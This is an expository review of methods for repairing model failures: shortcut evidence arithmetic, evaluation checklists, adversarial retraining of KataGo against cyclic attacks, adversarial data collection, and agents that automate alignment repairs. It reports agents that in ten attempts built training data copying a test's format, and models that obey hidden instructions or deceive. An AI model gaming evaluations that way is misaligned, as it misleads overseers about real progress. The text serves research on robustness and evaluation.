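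Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains why with a simple linear model that adds up the evidence from each cue. A cue that agrees with the label with probability p contributes log(p / (1 − p)), with a minus sign if it points to the wrong label. Each shortcut in UrbanCars would contribute 2.94. Suppose the car's shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, which contributes 2.20. The table gives the total evidence when the shape points to the right label, and the model is correct if the total is positive:

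| Misleading cues | Both shortcuts in use | Object shortcut removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Background | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Object | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Both | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

Removing the object shortcut makes the model fail on pictures with a misleading background, because the object no longer cancels out the background. But the lowest total rises from −3.7 to −0.7, so anyone who checked only the worst group would miss the regression. Alavi found the predicted pattern in deep networks on both synthetic and real images. The theory assumes that every training example has been edited to remove the shortcut. In simulations where only half were edited, 35% of the predicted regressions occurred.

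The model also shows why a repair may tolerate few wrong labels. Suppose that the car's shape agrees with the label 98% of the time and that one 95% shortcut remains. Some edits accidentally change the car but keep the old label, which weakens the evidence from its shape. The shortcut outweighs the shape once the share of such edits exceeds

(0.98 − 0.95) / (2 × 0.98 − 1) ≈ 3%

With no shortcuts left, the limit is 50%. These thresholds don't transfer directly to large networks, but they suggest that label errors do the most harm while a model can still use a shortcut.

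### A minimum evaluation

A repair needs at least five tests that compare the original model with the repaired one, because each test can reveal something the others miss.

- Held-out failures on new inputs. These show whether the repair works at all. Training on the replay data alone left accuracy on them at 9.9%, so further training of any kind was not enough.
- A random sample that includes successes, with results for each type of input. Someone should check its labels independently of the process that selected the training data. With 150 pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 3.3 points, so small regressions need larger samples. Rare but important combinations need examples of their own.
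- Reworded inputs. New wording lowered the repair rate in Qi and Wang's study from 82.8% to 75.4%. It also raised the original model's score from 10.0% to 25.1%, because they had selected the failures with the old wording. The improvement therefore shrank from about 73 points to 50.
- The same questions with the relevant evidence removed. For pictures, this can mean a black image. The model trained on unverified failures answered negation questions about six points better with a black image than with the real picture, a strong sign that it was relying on the wording.
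- Tasks that the repair didn't train. The model trained on bare "yes" or "no" answers reached 93.7% on the random sample and lost only 1.8 points when the researchers reworded the held-out failures. Its excess of "yes" answers showed up only on RePOPE.

Reworded test questions should include synonyms. None of the repair questions used the word "under". On new photographs of one object under another, the original model correctly accepted "under" and rejected "on" 84.5% of the time, while the repaired model did so 26.4% of the time. The repaired model usually answered "yes" to both. When the questions used "below" and "above", it got 99.6% of the same photographs right, and it chose the correct caption for all of them. A test that used only the words from training, or only captions, would have missed the damage.

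Tests on other tasks also need a scoring method that accepts different styles of answer. On MMBench, a general test of questions about pictures, the repaired model appeared to gain 6.5 points, but the official scoring program had failed to read 7.4% of the original model's longer responses. When Qi and Wang used a language model to extract the answers, the original model scored 85.6% and the repaired model 85.3%.

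## Does a repaired model withstand a new search for failures?

Testing a repaired model on known failures shows only whether the repair fixed what an earlier search found. Suppose an image model fails on 50 combinations of colour, shape and background, and a search finds 20 of them. After retraining, the model gets new pictures of all 20 right. Any failures that a second search finds will be among the other 30 or will have been caused by the retraining.

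Unlike a fixed test set, a search can also adapt to the repair. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on attacks against language-model agents, distinguishes attackers who know how a defence works from those who refine their attempts by repeatedly querying the model. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents trained to resist known adversaries lose their robustness when someone retrains the adversaries and changes their number. The loss isn't always total. According to *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), three standard attack methods succeeded 7% to 25% of the time against a language model trained alongside an attacker, compared with 45% to 62% against the original model.

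### The cyclic attack on Go programs

The fullest account of repairing a model and then searching for new failures comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The experiments used KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by playing against itself. KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. More search makes it stronger, and the amount of search is usually measured in visits, or search steps, per move.

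Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. Against KataGo without search, it won 99.9% of games by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days on one graphics processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

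The researchers then added a rule that prevents KataGo from passing early, and attacked again. The new adversary exploited an unrelated weakness. It won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough to make it far stronger than any human.

In these games, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. An amateur would save the ring by capturing the small group first, but KataGo does not. The adversary itself loses to amateurs, but KataGo's failure is systematic, because human experts have learned the adversary's strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

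### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to this cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions based on it. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against it and tested two more defences.

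One defence was repeated adversarial training. The researchers started with the original KataGo network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo to beat the current adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

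The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won. The last column compares the compute used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train the program it attacked.

| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary wins | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Original, 2022 | cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
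| Added positions, May 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
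| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. In February 2024, the developers added positions from this attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training data, but by May another cyclic adversary was winning most of its games.

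These percentages overstate the compute that some of the attacks needed. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days in total, but 3,378 of those had gone into an earlier adversary. Adapting that adversary took the other 293, or 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the network. The figure of 467% for the vision transformer also overstates the compute needed. That program was trained for only 563 GPU-days, and adapting the original adversary to it took 409.

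### Why the same kind of attack kept working

The new cyclic attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it. One uses a large oblong ring, and another keeps the inner group as small as possible. A human defends against all of them in the same way, but Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the programs learned from some rings did not carry over smoothly to others.

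One would expect that pattern if retraining filled cells of the factor grid without teaching the program the rule that connects them. In the nine-round experiment, each version of the program soon beat the adversary it had trained against in over 95% of games with 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier adversaries. Yet each new adversary needed only a variation on the ring to beat the program. If the program had learned to check whether any ring was about to run out of empty neighbouring points, these variations should not have worked.

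The reason the programs don't learn this rule is less certain. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. The result for the vision transformer counts against this, and the original adversary won 2.5% of games against that program without adaptation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never meet an opponent that builds such rings. Their experiments don't test that explanation directly.

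These tests also don't show that targeted data is useless. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. The defended programs were also harder to beat when they searched more. But the defence training weakened the nine-round version's ordinary play, and it lost 66% of its games against the original network. The newest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how later networks would fare.

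### Twenty rounds with human adversaries

People can act as the adversary in language tasks. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, paid crowd workers to write sentences that either followed or did not follow from one of ten paragraphs. In one condition, workers saw the answers of RoBERTa, a language model, and earned a bonus for fooling it with a sentence that other people could label correctly. After each round, the model trained on all the sentences collected so far. In a second condition, the model stayed the same throughout, and in a third, workers had no model to fool. Each condition had 20 rounds of 550 sentences.

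For the first four rounds, training on ordinary sentences gave the highest accuracy on an expert-written test set. By round 20, the model trained on sentences meant to fool its latest version made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the other model. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial sentences were more varied and contained fewer clues that revealed the answer without the paragraph. Each cost about twice as much as an ordinary sentence, but Wallace and colleagues still found them better value.

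Workers fooled the updated model less often as the rounds went on, though they were still succeeding in round 20, the last. The improvement was largely limited to the ten paragraphs on which they had searched for failures. The model had about 700 training sentences for each of these paragraphs. On two outside tests, including HANS, in which shared words are misleading, all three models did about as well as the original.

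### Profiling weaknesses anew in each round

Human adversaries are slow, so a faster approach is to have the model write its own training questions. Repeated training on model output can cause model collapse, which narrows what the model can do. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on accumulated synthetic mathematics questions. Some of its strong skills, such as handling money, improved, while some weak ones, such as algebra, got worse.

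Their method, KITE, repeats four steps:

1. Estimate which skills the current model lacks. A language model tags every training question with the skills it needs. A statistical model from educational testing then assumes that a correct answer requires all of these skills, apart from slips and lucky guesses. Suppose a question needs only algebra, slips happen 10% of the time, and guesses succeed 20% of the time. If mastery was an even bet beforehand, one wrong answer lowers its probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 11%.
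2. Have the model write questions about the weak skills. To avoid the most predictable questions, the program multiplies the probability of each possible next word by its rank raised to a small power, which favours less likely words.
3. Sample several answers to each question and keep questions on which the answers disagree to a moderate degree. If they all agree, the question probably has little to teach, and if they disagree wildly, it may be out of reach.
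4. Get answers from a stronger model, add the results to all earlier data, and train again from the same starting model.

Llama-3-8B's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 43.5% to 45.2% after five rounds. Training on the original human data alone raised it to 44.6%. Without the weakness profiles, the average was 43.2%, slightly below the starting score. An earlier method that used weakness profiles but skipped the third step did no better than training on the human data. In a longer run with a smaller Llama model, scores on all four tests rose through nine rounds, but the gains shrank.

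The gains over human data are small, and they don't show that the weak skills recovered, because Luo and colleagues did not measure the skills again after training with KITE. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger model that supplied the answers. Profiling the model again in each round would also miss any failure that no skill tag describes.

### Repairs by automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also automated the choice of repair. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, tried each for about half an hour on one GPU, and used the scores to plan the next attempt. The agents could not train on test data or on answers from a stronger model, so about three quarters of their methods used text that the model under repair had written.

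The best method for deception used minimal pairs, which are texts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. Gemma-2-2B can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it may continue a passage that says Sydney without correcting it. Training only on corrections could teach the model to contradict any statement, so the agent used pairs in which it had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. With 2,000 to 2,600 such examples and related ones, the method closed 82% of the gap between the original score and a perfect score on the tests where the agents were trying to improve performance.

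Chen and his co-authors checked generalisation with a held-out test of the same misbehaviour in a different setting, with models up to 4.7 times as large, and with audits in which another language model invented new scenarios. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. In the audits, which come closest to a new search, it reduced the average deception score from 7.5 to 5.7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), only 28% of the possible improvement. A mid-ranked method scored 5.4, so the top method's extra progress on the known tests seems to have brought no further benefit in the audits. The audit scale isn't equivalent to the one used in the known tests, because an audit scores the worst behaviour in a conversation.

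Repairs aimed at a single test generalised much worse. One team of agents tried to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the text it processes. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the target test but only 2.0% on a second test, and it widened the gap on a third by 11.9%. In ten of the 1,601 attempts, agents tried to game the process by building training data that copied the format of a test.

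Many of the methods changed the training procedure along with the data. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues repeated the search for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. When the agents could change the data freely but had to use ordinary fine-tuning, they closed 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when they could change anything. This suggests that better data alone can't repair every failure, though the comparison used only one run of each kind on one small model.

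Data alone did much better on a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and about 2,400 examples raised that model's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose among more than 50 attempts, so this score doesn't come from an independent search.

### What a clean search shows

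Suppose someone tests a repaired model on 1,000 fresh inputs, drawn independently, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

If a repaired model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, 0.3% is an upper bound on its failure rate with 95% confidence, because a model with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 inputs would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

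The bound holds only for the mix of inputs that the tests came from. If red triangles make up 1% of that mix, the 1,000 tests include about ten of them, and the failure rate on red triangles could be as high as 26% even if the model passes all ten. Rewording 50 questions 20 times each doesn't give 1,000 independent tests. If the rewordings of a question always succeed or fail together, there are effectively 50 tests and the bound is about 6%. A judge that misses half of all failures doubles the bound from 0.3% to 0.6%.

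Passing the test is even weaker evidence after repeated repair attempts. If ten successive repairs each leave the failure rate at 0.3%, and each version is tested on 1,000 new inputs, the chance that at least one version passes without a failure is about 40%.

An adversary doesn't draw inputs at random, so its failure to win gives no such bound. In the nine-round Go experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth versions of the program seemed unusually robust until the final adversary beat them all. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. One can still report how much effort went into the search. An adversary trained for 1,401 GPU-days won 4% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits, and one trained for 7,337 GPU-days won 59%.
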